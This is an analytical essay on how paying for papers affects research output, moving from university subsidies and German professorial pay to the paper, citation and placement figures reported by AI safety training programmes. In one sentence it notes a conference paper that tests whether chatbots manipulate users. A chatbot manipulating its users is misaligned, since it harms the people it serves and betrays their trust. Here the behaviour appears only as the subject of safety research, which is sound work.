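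At 100,000 rand each, the 2,891 papers in probably predatory journals would have brought universities about 289 million rand. No university broke a rule by claiming the money, because each journal was on a recognised list when its papers appeared. Haq-Williams (2021), reporting a talk by Mouton, also describes Andrew Kerr and Phillip de Jager's argument that universities that avoided such journals lost money to those that published in them heavily. This would follow if universities share a limited sum, as they did in Australia.

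The department later told universities that it would not subsidise papers in predatory journals. According to Mouton, the number of South African papers in them then declined, which is useful evidence that the subsidy had encouraged them. But growing publicity about predatory journals may also have contributed, as may a policy change at the National Research Foundation, which funds research grants. In March 2017 it reserved the right to reject applications that showed evidence of predatory practices. Any count based on subsidy claims would also fall automatically once universities could no longer claim for these papers. In 2021 the department was still developing a Research Quality Framework to close loopholes and penalise repeated abuse.

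### The effect on impact

Mouton and Valentine's figures put an upper limit on how much predatory journals could have lowered South Africa's average impact, although they did not measure citations. If none of the 3,906 papers in those journals had been cited, they would have reduced the average for all subsidised papers by only 3.4%. At Fort Hare, where such papers made up a quarter of output, the reduction would have been about 25%.

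These limits assume that the authors would otherwise have published nothing. If a quick publication replaced a better paper, the loss would be larger and would not appear in any count of predatory papers. The figures also leave out the other 96.6% of subsidised papers. Some may have been weak papers in respectable journals, but payment records cannot be used to identify them because each earned the same subsidy as a good paper.

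## Performance pay in Germany and grants that do not pay by the paper

Paying for papers usually changes both what earns money and how much money researchers or their universities have, and either change could raise the number of papers. Germany changed how it paid professors without raising their average pay, which helps to separate the effect of the incentive from that of extra money. Two American funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), have given researchers money without paying by the paper, which helps to show the effect of funding alone.

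### Germany's new pay scheme for professors

Under the old scheme, a German professor's salary rose every two years until age 49, regardless of how much the professor published. A federal law of February 2002 introduced a basic salary that did not rise with age and let universities add bonuses for performance. The states had until January 2005 to apply it. Professors already in permanent posts kept the old pay unless they changed jobs, renegotiated their contracts or chose to switch.

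About 75% of the bonus money up to 2008 went to professors whom a university wanted to hire or keep. These professors negotiated the amount, often by showing an offer from elsewhere. Universities also paid bonuses for work done over several years in a professor's current job. Some professors agreed to targets, such as a number of publications and grants within three or five years.

Besides the number of a professor's publications, universities considered their impact or the rank of the journals, as well as grants, prizes, teaching evaluations and the jobs that former students had found. They also decided whom to reward and by how much, so professors did not receive a fixed amount per paper.

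Ytsma (2022), in *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation*, gives figures that show how much stronger the incentive became.

| | Old pay | New pay |
|---|---|---|
| Professors receiving a bonus | 16.5% | 77% (2006) |
| Share of all professors' pay available for bonuses | 3.55% | about 26% |
| Size of bonuses per month | usually 490–750 euros | up to 5,241 euros, or more in special cases |

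The law required average pay to stay the same, so the larger bonuses came out of basic salaries. A general pay rise therefore could not explain any change in output.

### Effort and selection

Performance pay can raise output by changing how people work or by drawing more productive people into the jobs that offer it. Ytsma estimated the two effects separately, using records of 50,174 academics who held permanent posts at German public universities between 1999 and 2013.

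To measure effort, she followed individual academics over time. She compared 2,844 who got their first permanent post in 2005–2007, and went straight onto the new pay scheme, with 3,197 who got theirs in 2002–2004, under the old one. Germany had no tenure track, so academics had to negotiate with a new university to get a permanent post. Those who expected to negotiate after 2004 therefore had a reason to build a stronger record as soon as the law passed in 2002.

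The table shows how much more the first group's output changed after 2002 than the comparison group's. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Ytsma's standard errors.

| Measure for each academic | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | +18% | +10% to +27% |
| Total citations | +14% | +1% to +29% |
| Average citations per publication | −10% | −20% to +2% |
| Average impact factor of the journals | −9% | −15% to −3% |

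The increase is almost one extra paper per academic every three years. It began soon after the law passed, and output did not rise again when the academics entered the new scheme and could earn bonuses on the job. They therefore seem to have responded mainly to the prospect of a better offer. Most of the bonus money also went into such offers.

If the papers they would have written anyway were cited as often as before, the totals imply that the extra papers were cited about three quarters as often as the others (13.8 divided by 18.3). Total impact would then have risen while average impact fell. But the rise in total citations is less certain than the rise in papers. When Ytsma checked the results by assigning academics to the two groups by the age at which people usually get a permanent post, rather than the year they actually got one, publications still rose by 10%, but total citations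 rose by only 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

She found no increase in the most-cited papers. The additional work fell in the low and middle parts of the citation range. The results also varied with how productive the academics had been before the reform:

- **The less productive half** published 24% more papers, but rarely produced highly cited work.
- **The most productive tenth** published 22% more papers, but no more of the highest quality.
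- **The two tenths just below them** published no more papers overall, and 25% and 32% fewer papers among the most-cited 10%.

The less productive half added few papers in absolute terms, because the median academic published nothing in a typical year. The fall among the two tenths just below the top is the clearest evidence from any country that an incentive harmed work researchers would otherwise have done, as the multitask argument predicts. But each tenth contains only a few hundred people, and Ytsma tested many groups and measures, so chance may have exaggerated the fall.

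Several checks support the main result. Output in the two groups followed similar trends before 2002. Ytsma found no gap between two earlier groups who both entered under the old pay system. Productive academics were no more likely to get a permanent post after the reform than before, so the new group did not simply contain better researchers. Papers did not get shorter or gain more authors, so splitting studies and adding names do not explain the growth.

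Ytsma measured selection by studying professors who had held permanent posts before 2005 and could move to performance pay by changing jobs or renegotiating. Productive professors change jobs and renegotiate more often under any system, so she compared this group with professors already on performance pay, whose pay scheme did not change with a new contract. Productivity predicted a new contract more strongly when it meant switching to performance pay. The old scale paid older professors more, so they had more to lose by switching, and those who did switch were more productive.

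Performance pay therefore attracted more productive professors. This evidence covers only moves within German universities. Ytsma's model implies that performance pay would also draw better researchers into academic careers, but she did not observe that directly.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Franzoni and colleagues' result that Germany and Spain, which tied pay or promotion to publications, published 34% more papers in *Science*. Ytsma's evidence is stronger for Germany because it follows individuals across all fields, while Franzoni and colleagues' estimate comes from one journal and two countries.

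### Long grants that tolerate failure

Short grants can discourage risky research if scientists must show results to renew them. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers advised him to drop one of them, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of his effort on it anyway, and within four years had strong evidence that it worked. He later shared a Nobel prize for the mice the technique made possible, but he wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

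In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) asked whether a different kind of funding would encourage scientists to take more risks. They compared scientists at HHMI, a non-profit that funds biomedical research, with similar scientists on NIH grants.

| | HHMI | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
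| What the funder chooses | A person, who can change projects | A project with defined results |
| First review | Lenient about early failure | Unforgiving of failure |
| Record reviewed | Five papers and a short proposal | A nearly full list of achievements |

HHMI also continues funding for two years after ending an appointment. Its scientists published 29 articles on average in their first five years, and reviewers consider only about a sixth of them. This selective review resembles China's 2020 limit on representative works.

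The study followed, through 2006, 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993–1995, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a blog post about the research. Azoulay and his co-authors compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and who resembled the HHMI scientists on the factors that influence appointment. A comparison with average scientists would have been misleading, because HHMI chooses people who are already successful.

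They then used propensity-score weighting, which estimates each scientist's chance of appointment from their earlier record and gives more weight to comparison scientists who looked likely to be appointed. They compared the two weighted groups using difference-in-differences, as in the Finnish study of bonuses.

In the working paper, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), *Incentives and Creativity*, as revised in January 2011, they estimate that HHMI appointment increased:

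- the number of papers by 39%
- papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%
- papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier paper, allowing for age, by 35%

Suppose the comparison scientists publish 100 papers, of which four are among the most-cited 1% and 20 are failures by this measure. The HHMI scientists would then publish 139 papers, with about eight in the top 1% and 27 failures. Their share of top papers would be 5.6%, compared with 4% for the comparison scientists, while failures would make up about a fifth of both groups' papers.

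Azoulay and colleagues take the additional failures as a sign that HHMI scientists took more risks. But failures grew no faster than papers, so each paper was no more likely to fail. The steady failure rate is more useful as evidence against the idea that HHMI had merely picked scientists whose work was about to improve, because an improvement across all their papers should have lowered it. The subjects these scientists studied provide better evidence of exploration. After appointment, their papers had more novel keywords, their topics changed more, and a wider range of journals cited them.

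HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have noticed promise that the scientists' earlier records did not show. Azoulay and colleagues also list possible explanations besides time and freedom, including greater resources, contact with other HHMI scientists, better students, and prestige that attracts citations. Ytsma similarly criticizes studies of grants and awards for having difficulty separating the effect of money from that of the incentives attached to it.

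### Education grants and the age of papers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research projects and does not pay per paper. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 8,715 education grants that the NSF awarded between 1990 and 2020 in the preprint *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*. They compared researchers who had received their first grant with researchers who would receive one later, so that both groups were good enough to win a grant.

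The table shows the estimated change after the grant in each of four NSF divisions. CiteScore measures how often other papers cite the articles in a journal.

| Division | Papers per year | Citations per paper | Journal CiteScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate education | +0.071 | −14.7 | −0.41 |
| Research on learning | +0.076 | −13.4 | −0.34 |
| Undergraduate education | +0.079 | −11.8 | −0.33 |
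| Human resource development | +0.074 | −9.3 | −0.27 |

All the changes are statistically significant except the fall in citations for human resource development. Gao and colleagues define output as the number of papers a year, so the gain is only about one extra paper every 13 years. If they used the logarithm of that number without saying so, the gain is about 7–8%.

The fall in citations could reflect only the papers' age, because those written after a grant have had less time to collect citations. Gao and colleagues do not say that they counted citations over a fixed number of years. Their model subtracts the average for each publication year, which removes the problem if newer papers all lose the same number of citations. But the loss is more likely to be proportional, and then researchers with more citations lose more.

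Suppose papers from 2010 have had time to collect only half as many citations as papers from 2000, and the grants have no effect.

| Researcher | Citations per paper, 2000 | Citations per paper, 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded in 2005 | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Funded in 2015 | 40 | 20 | −20 |

The comparison would show that the grant reduced citations by ten per paper, close to the published estimates. This requires earlier grant winners to have been more highly cited to begin with, which is plausible but not certain. The estimates by decade fit this explanation because the fall in citations was small in the 1990s and largest in the 2010s, when papers had the least time to be cited.

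Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, but this probably does not explain the whole fall. The journals' CiteScores also fell, and these do not depend on how long one paper has been available. Two years after the grant, citations per paper had already fallen by between 10 and 16, slightly more than the average fall over all the later years. If newer papers' lack of time were the cause, the fall should have kept growing. Counting citations within a fixed period, such as five years from publication, would show how much of the fall is real.

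The preprint has other weaknesses. Output rose in the year of the award, probably too soon for the funded work to have been published. Researchers may win grants when they already have papers on the way, as Gao and colleagues partly concede when they mention "prior momentum". They also left out grants that no indexed paper had acknowledged, which removes some researchers who published little afterwards and so inflates the estimated effect on output. Their description of the sample contains an error as well, since 8,428 grants remain after all the exclusions but the final sample has 8,715.

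Gao and colleagues suggest that some education research may attract few citations because it is meant for teachers and policymakers. But in their estimates, citations fell more after grants for theoretical projects than after grants for practical ones in all four divisions. Citations did not fall significantly after grants for projects that combined theory and practice, though those estimates are imprecise.

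### Rule, length and amount

The German reform is the best evidence that a payment rule by itself can raise the number of papers, because average pay did not change. It also shows that average impact can fall even when universities consider quality. Universities looked at journal rank and citations as well as the number of papers, yet academics mainly added papers of low or middling impact. The reform cannot show whether a plain count would have lowered average impact more, because no German university relied on a count alone.

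The NSF study suggests that average impact can fall after researchers receive money that is not paid by the paper. If so, a falling average in a country that pays for papers could come from the extra money, or from any expansion of research, rather than from paying by the paper. The NSF evidence is much weaker than the German evidence. Recipients also still had an incentive to publish, because they needed publications for promotion and future grants.

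HHMI's scientists published more papers, and the gain was even larger for top-cited papers, so higher output does not have to lower impact. Their long terms and lenient first reviews may be the reason, but they probably also had more money, and nobody has separated the two effects. Comparing them with NSF grant holders does not help much, because the HHMI scientists were elite biomedical researchers and the NSF grant holders worked in education.

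A funder could separate these causes by randomly assigning equally good applicants to different grants. Some would receive a standard three-year grant, others the same amount per year for seven years, and others a larger annual amount for three years. If the seven-year group produced more top-cited papers per year than the better-funded three-year group, length would matter more than annual funding. A fourth group could receive the standard grant plus a bonus for each paper, to test the effect of paying per paper.

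## Paper counts and headcounts reported by AI safety field-building programmes

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute paid scientists for years of work and judged them later on a few chosen papers. Programmes that train AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, also pay for people's time rather than for each paper. But they mostly describe their success to donors and applicants by counting papers, citations and participants, which all grow with activity, whatever its quality.

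In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the funder, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, raised its grants for technical AI safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. With an increase this large, the field will probably produce more papers and more trained people even if its field-building programmes are no better than before.

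### What the programmes publish

MATS is a 10-to-12-week fellowship in which participants do a project under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic or Redwood Research. In autumn 2026, its home page listed more than 215 publications from the previous four years, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 publications had at least 59 citations each. The non-profit Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with experts. Apart Research holds weekend hackathons, in which participants write up a project within 48 hours, and offers the most promising participants a fellowship of four to six months.

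| Organisation | Papers and other outputs | Participants | People placed in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 215+ publications | 446 fellows by about the start of 2026 | 75% of alumni from before 2026 |
| Kairos | 50+ publications from SPAR | 800+ people in SPAR | about 80, from all its programmes |
| Apart Research | 22 peer-reviewed papers and 485 hackathon reports | 5,000+ in hackathons, 105 fellows | 30 |

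The three publication counts measure different things. Apart Research counts its 22 peer-reviewed papers separately from its hackathon reports, and the total would be 507 if it called both publications. SPAR's count does not distinguish papers in journals or conferences from preprints, which authors post online before or without peer review. The MATS website's list of outputs, *Summer 2022*, includes a 2023 post about strings of text that made GPT models behave strangely. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research first appears. The website credits it with 18 citations and dates it to April 2026, so a chart of output by year based on the list would put it in the wrong year.

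SPAR's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to published papers or preprints. Kairos reports 80 projects for autumn 2025 alone, so that round should eventually produce more than 40 papers. The total of just over 50 papers for the programme's whole history therefore looks too low. It may be out of date, or it may count only papers accepted by a conference or journal.

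Other organisations lead with different quantities. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026), which studies trends in AI, lists over a hundred outputs and more than ten million dollars raised. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that a public research programme awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Money raised or awarded is an input. It shows that an organisation can attract or distribute funds, but a project that has just begun has not yet affected anyone's safety.

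Some organisations describe their work in enough detail for a reader to judge it. AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme, lists the results of each of its 2025 projects and names the people who worked on it. GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, calls 2025 its most productive research year but also lists the questions its researchers tried to answer, such as what data governments need to understand AI's economic effects.

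### Why citation totals rise

Shortly before the January 2026 deadline for its summer programme, MATS reported more than 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. By autumn, the number of papers had risen by about 43% and citations by 130%. Citations per paper therefore rose from about 49 to 79, so volume and average impact appear to have risen together.

Most of the increase in citations must have come from the older papers. If their citations had not changed, the 65 or so new papers would have needed an average of 148 citations each within months. If the new papers averaged ten citations, the older ones would have gone from 7,400 to about 16,350. The rise reflects well on the work MATS fellows did in earlier years, but it is almost no evidence about the papers they added in 2026.

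Neither a citation total nor an h-index can fall, because papers do not lose citations. The h-index has one advantage over a paper count, which is that a thousand more uncited papers would leave it at 59. But it still rises with time and with the size of the programme, so it cannot show whether a typical fellow's work is getting better.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis that appears to be for internal use, breaks the figures down by cohort. It splits each of cohorts 5 to 8 into two groups, the second probably made up of fellows who stayed for an extension. The table combines the two groups.

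| Cohort | People tracked | Share with a publication after the programme | Average citations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 65% | 44 |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 35 |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 16 |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 7 |
| 9 | 87 | 14% | 2 |

The analysis attributes MATS's apparent decline as it grew to differences in publishing time, since cohort 9 had had about six months to publish and cohort 6 about two years. A programme that compares this year's citation total with last year's can just as easily make the opposite mistake and see improvement, because citations accumulate. Counting citations within a fixed period would avoid both mistakes.

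The same analysis suggests that some of these papers would have existed without MATS. Its model used applications to predict who would later publish, and it ranked a person who published above one who did not between 72% and 78% of the time. Those rates are probably inflated, because the researchers tested the model on the same small groups they had fitted it to. For the latest cohorts, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for the applicant's publication record. A programme that selects people who already publish will report many papers even if it teaches them nothing.

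### Placements and who counts as placed

A placement is a participant who later works in the field. Placement figures depend on what counts as work in the field and on who answers the survey. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. That share included 29% who were doing independent research and 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems. If independent research does not count as a placement, the figure drops to 49%.

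Alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni, and 56 of those who replied were working on alignment. The true share was therefore between 36%, if no non-respondents were working on alignment, and 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, reaching more cohorts. According to the unsigned analysis, participation was voluntary and the results are best read as MATS's maximum impact. This caveat matters less for publications in cohorts 6 and 7, where 74% and 73% of respondents reported one, close to the 76% and 77% found in the separate tracker some months later. In cohort 5, however, all ten respondents reported a publication, against 65% in the tracker.

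There is no similar check on the survey's employment figures, which are inconsistent. A table shows 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort at an AI safety organisation, but the summary beneath it gives 50–80% or more. The table also shows most respondents in every cohort except one at a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most advanced AI models. Many people must therefore appear in both columns, probably because they work on safety at such a company. A headline percentage does not show whether someone at a company racing to build more powerful AI should count as "placed in AI safety".

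Kairos explains its count of about 80 placements in more detail. An AI agent searched for past participants who now hold full-time AI safety jobs, and staff then checked each person. They counted only jobs at organisations they considered committed to reducing AI risk, which they call a relatively high bar. Kairos says it is less sure how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. It argues that it caused many of the moves because many of the people had taken part in no other AI safety programme. This is some evidence, but people who find a programme on their own might also have applied for jobs without it.

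The count of 80 also cannot be compared with MATS's 75%. It would be a rate of about 10% if Kairos had supported only the 800 people in SPAR, and the rate is lower because Kairos has supported others too. SPAR is part-time and admits hundreds of people a round, while MATS is a full-time fellowship that admits 4–7% of applicants. Kairos also used a stricter definition of a placement. These differences explain the gap between the rates at least as much as the quality of the training does.

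### Measures of quality

Programmes publish some evidence about quality, mostly from people connected to them. MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows. MATS (2026), an overview from the same unsigned analysis, reports average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of cohorts 6 to 9, with about 25–35% of fellows rated as high quality. These steady ratings are some evidence that standards held up as the programme took in more people, but mentors may rate fellows relative to their cohort, or become more generous as they get used to the scheme. Ratings for separate skills also rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors formed one overall impression of each fellow.

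Mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme judged 77% of 56 participants capable of writing a first-author paper for a top conference. In the 2025 survey, about a third of the 106 respondents from cohorts 4 to 8 reported a paper at a top-tier conference, and about two thirds reported a publication of any kind. The comparison does not show that mentors were too optimistic, because the two groups overlap little and many respondents had recently finished the programme.

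In a fundraising appeal for MATS, Ryan Kidd wrote that participants had rated the latest programme 9.4 out of 10 on average. Satisfaction matters to applicants, but people may enjoy a programme that does not change their careers. Apart Research has stronger evidence, from outside judges. The ICLR 2025 machine learning conference selected its paper testing whether chatbots manipulate users for an oral presentation, as it did only about 1.8% of submissions. That selection does not show the quality of Apart's other 21 papers.

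Most estimates of what would have happened without a programme come from participants' own opinions. Apart Research quotes a former fellow who estimated that the fellowship had advanced his career by one and a half to two years. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 people said the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé and 24 by giving them professional connections. A stronger résumé may help someone get a job over an equally good candidate without adding anyone to the field.

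The funder's assessment isn't fully independent either. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to what became MATS in 2019, giving $250,000 to what was then a student side project. Berger now presents MATS as an example of an early bet that succeeded, and discloses that his wife works there as a research manager. He picked examples that had turned out well, so we can't tell from them how often such bets succeed.

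### Whether anyone pays for the counts

These programmes do not advertise a payment per paper. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow $19,200 for living costs and $24,000 for computing, plus free housing and food, and none of this depends on publishing. SPAR gave out $7,000 in prizes in one year for the best posters and talks at its demonstration day. The prizes reward quality as judged on the day, and they are too few to matter to most participants. So the studies of Australia, Norway and China do not apply directly to these programmes.

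Apart Research comes closest to quoting a price per paper, telling donors that about $5,000 lets it help one fellow turn a proposal into a conference paper. Donors pay for this support beforehand, and fellows earn nothing extra for publishing. However, $5,000 would be the cost per paper only if every fellow published one. If each of the 105 fellows had cost $5,000, the 22 peer-reviewed papers would have cost about $24,000 each. This estimate is too high if early fellows cost less or some papers are still under review, but it is a better guide than $5,000 to what a donation buys.

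Counts could still work as a soft payment if they influence whether a funder renews a grant. The value of one more paper to a programme would then be

value per paper = (increase in the chance of renewal per paper) × (size of the grant).

Suppose a programme is applying for $3 million, and ten more papers would raise its chance of success from 70% to 71%. Each paper then adds $3,000 to its expected funding (0.001 × $3 million), the same order of magnitude as what an Australian university earned per publication in 2002. If the funder ignores papers, they add nothing. Measuring the effect would require funders' decisions on many programmes with similar budgets and placement records but different numbers of papers, and nobody appears to have done this.

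Scattered evidence suggests that funders care less about papers than about placements. Berger describes MATS's success in terms of its number of fellows, its low acceptance rate and the jobs its alumni hold, without mentioning papers. When Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, it described its growth and its 80 placements but gave no publication count. Apart Research, discussing its funding difficulties, wrote that between 9 and 15 of its researchers had presented at each of three major AI conferences, but that its focus on academic work had made it less visible on LessWrong, where key funders might have noticed it.

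These are public statements, and Apart Research has an interest in blaming its difficulties on visibility. Still, if grants depend on any count, it is more likely to be placements than papers. A programme could then raise its placement count by admitting people who were about to enter the field anyway, or by defining an AI safety job more loosely. Most of the research on incentives concerns papers, so it can only suggest that this might happen.

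Participants have their own career reasons to publish. Apart Research says that papers give its alumni the credentials they need to work in AI safety, and MATS scores applicants on their publication record. These incentives are closer to the German case than to a cash bonus, because German academics published more to win better offers, though mostly papers of low or middling impact.

### What carries over from the incentive studies

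The most relevant warning comes from the Czech Republic, where researchers wrote many more conference papers when these earned about as much as articles. A bare publication count also gives every item equal weight. According to Apart Research, about $1,000 supports one participant in developing a proposal, and many recent proposals went straight into NeurIPS workshops, smaller meetings attached to a leading machine learning conference. A full conference paper costs $5,000. If every proposal succeeded, $5,000 would fund five workshop papers or one conference paper, so a programme that wanted a higher count would choose the workshops.

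There is no sign that Apart Research tries to maximise its totals. It deliberately drops most participants after each stage to support the strongest projects, which would be a poor strategy for maximising them. But a programme could do so, and a donor who compared programmes only by their totals would reward it.

Reported counts can also grow when another organisation gets credit for existing work. If a MATS fellow writes a paper with a mentor at an AI company while enrolled in a doctoral programme, MATS, the company and the university can each count the whole paper. Adding up their reports would count that paper three times and inflate the field's apparent output, as with the joint papers of Australian universities. Several programmes can also count the same person. Someone who attended an Apart Research hackathon, joined SPAR and then completed MATS might appear in all three sets of placements.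 Kairos has tried to identify people who took part only in its own programmes, which at least addresses the problem.

Paper counts also depend on how the field is defined. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that researchers had published about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, around 2% of all AI articles. Its definition included subjects such as algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. A count limited to risks from the most advanced AI, which MATS concentrates on, would be far smaller. If researchers begin to describe ordinary work on reliability as AI safety because more money is available under that name, the broad count will rise faster than the amount of new research.

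The comparison with universities is also weaker because governments divided money among dozens of universities by a fixed rule, while a few funders support most of these programmes and decide case by case. A funder's staff can read the papers and ask researchers they trust, so a padded publication list may harm a programme. But if one large funder misjudges a programme, few others can correct the mistake.

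AI safety researchers also have no official list of approved outlets like the one that let South African universities collect subsidies for papers in predatory journals. Without a list, they have no incentive to choose a listed journal over a good one, but they also lose the minimum check that a list provides. They can post a result on a forum the same week they get it and receive criticism from specialists within days. Citation databases cover forum posts poorly, so an influential post can look like a failure when judged by citations.

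The field is growing so fast that before-and-after comparisons are almost useless. SPAR advertised 130 projects for spring 2026, which it estimates is about 50% more than in the previous round, and says it did not lower its standards for mentors. Even so, mentors may have less time for each participant. A larger field also produces more citations to earlier papers, so citation totals rise even if the papers are no more useful. A fair comparison would normalise citations against those of other AI safety papers from the same year.

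### Cheaper papers and more submissions

AI tools make it easier to write a paper, so a paper count is weaker evidence of effort, even when nobody is paid per paper. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford held Agents4Science, a conference for papers whose main author was an AI system, and accepted 48 papers. Human researchers worked closely with the AI on some of them, so the count is evidence only that such papers exist and can pass some form of review.

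Submissions to ordinary conferences are also rising. Particle.news' *NeurIPS 2025 Ends With Record Attendance, Deep Split on Interpretability* reports more than 21,000 submissions and more than 5,000 accepted papers. NeurIPS received about 15,700 submissions in 2024, so the number grew by more than a third in a year. The growth of the AI industry contributed to the increase, and AI writing tools may have too, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

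NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so unlike the journal *Science*, it publishes more papers as submissions rise. A training programme whose NeurIPS paper count increased by 25% in 2025 would have grown more slowly than the conference. The programme's share of all NeurIPS papers would be a better measure than its paper count.

An invented example shows how faster writing affects a paper count. A fellow works 480 hours in a 12-week programme and can finish two papers, each taking 160 hours of experiments and 80 hours of writing. If an AI tool cuts the writing to 20 hours per paper, the fellow can finish 2.7 papers, a third more, with no improvement in the experiments. The fellow could instead write two papers and spend the 120 hours saved on checking the results. The paper count would rise only in the first case, although the second may be better for the field. Holmstrom and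 Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured tasks applies here even without a payment, as long as the count affects someone's prospects.

Applications show a similar pattern. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says many more of them seem weak, while the number of strong ones rose more slowly. It attributes much of the new interest to recent events in AI. The additional strong applications help a programme find good researchers, while the others mainly add screening work. MATS also found that reviewers tended to give lower scores to applications in which a detector found more AI-written text.

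### An invented programme that grows from 60 to 150 people

Suppose a fellowship expands from 60 participants to 150. All the figures below are invented, and "top-cited" here means the top 10%.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 150 | +150% |
| Papers | 80 | 200 | +150% |
| Papers per participant | 1.33 | 1.33 | none |
| Top-cited papers | 8 | 12 | +50% |
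| Share of papers that are top-cited | 10% | 6% | −40% |
| Top-cited papers per 100 participants | 13.3 | 8 | −40% |

If productivity means papers, the programme could truthfully tell donors that it had expanded two and a half times without becoming less productive, since papers per participant held steady at 1.33. The steady ratio also rules out one kind of dilution, in which new participants join and publish nothing.

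The programme's top-cited papers rose from 8 to 12 as its output grew from 80 papers to 200. This supports a claim that the larger programme produced more outstanding work, and a donor who cares about the total should be pleased. But only four of the 120 additional papers, or about 3%, were top-cited, compared with 10% of the original 80. By definition, 10% of the field's papers are top-cited, so the programme fell from the field's average to 6%, when an average programme would have had 20 top-cited papers out of 200.

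The fall in the share of top-cited papers could also be chance. With only 8 and 12 such papers in the two years, the 95% range for the difference runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Two years are therefore poor evidence that the expansion lowered quality, and a donor should wait for more cohorts before concluding that it did.

If the budget grew in step with the programme, from $3 million to $7.5 million, each top-cited paper cost $375,000 before the expansion and $625,000 after it, and the four additional papers cost about $1.1 million each. Whether that is too much depends on what else the money could have bought. A programme's cost per person can also rise as it grows. MATS's computing allowance went from $12,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026 to $8,000 a month in the autumn, about twice as much per month, so later fellows could run larger experiments.

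A donor would also need to know what the participants would have done otherwise. The expansion added four top-cited papers to the world's total if the 90 additional people would have left research, but only one if they would have written three elsewhere. Outside experts could rate a random sample of papers without knowing which cohort produced them, which would help to show whether the work had become weaker without waiting years for citations.

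### The programmes' defence

The programmes can reply that papers were never their main product. MATS, for example, describes its purpose as solving the AI safety talent shortage. Suppose the invented programme placed 40 of its 60 participants in relevant jobs before the expansion and 80 of its 150 afterwards. The placement rate would have fallen from 67% to 53%, but the field would have gained 40 more people than before, which could matter more than any change in the papers.

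Some useful participants write no papers. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's greatest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, the people who run organisations and start projects. MATS then began a track for founders and field-builders. A programme that moved money from research to such a track would report fewer papers, and a donor who relied on the count would mistake the change for a decline.

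Another advantage of early counts is that anyone can check them. A donor can look up the papers on MATS's list, but nobody can yet verify a claim that a fellowship reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. This is a good reason to publish the counts, especially with the titles, but they do not measure the reduction in risk. It is also harder to check whether a paper was worth writing than whether it exists.

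Impact takes years to appear in citations, as MATS's cohort table shows, but the argument that it takes years is less convincing for careers. Kairos first assumed that its most promising participants would need one to three years to make a difference, and now estimates about five to nine months. The estimate covers perhaps the top tenth of people in SPAR, and may reflect how Kairos chose them. If it is roughly right, funders need not wait long for evidence on jobs.

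The best comparison group for MATS may be waitlisted applicants who never received a place, since they resemble the weakest of those admitted more closely than an average researcher would. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, which made about 120 offers and waitlisted around 63 more applicants. MATS could follow those admitted and those who missed out for two years and compare their jobs and papers. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second were working in AI safety, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the programme would probably have made a difference. Combining several cohorts would narrow the margin. Comparing only applicants whom mentors had ranked close together would make the test fairer, since those near the top of the offer list would probably have done well anyway.
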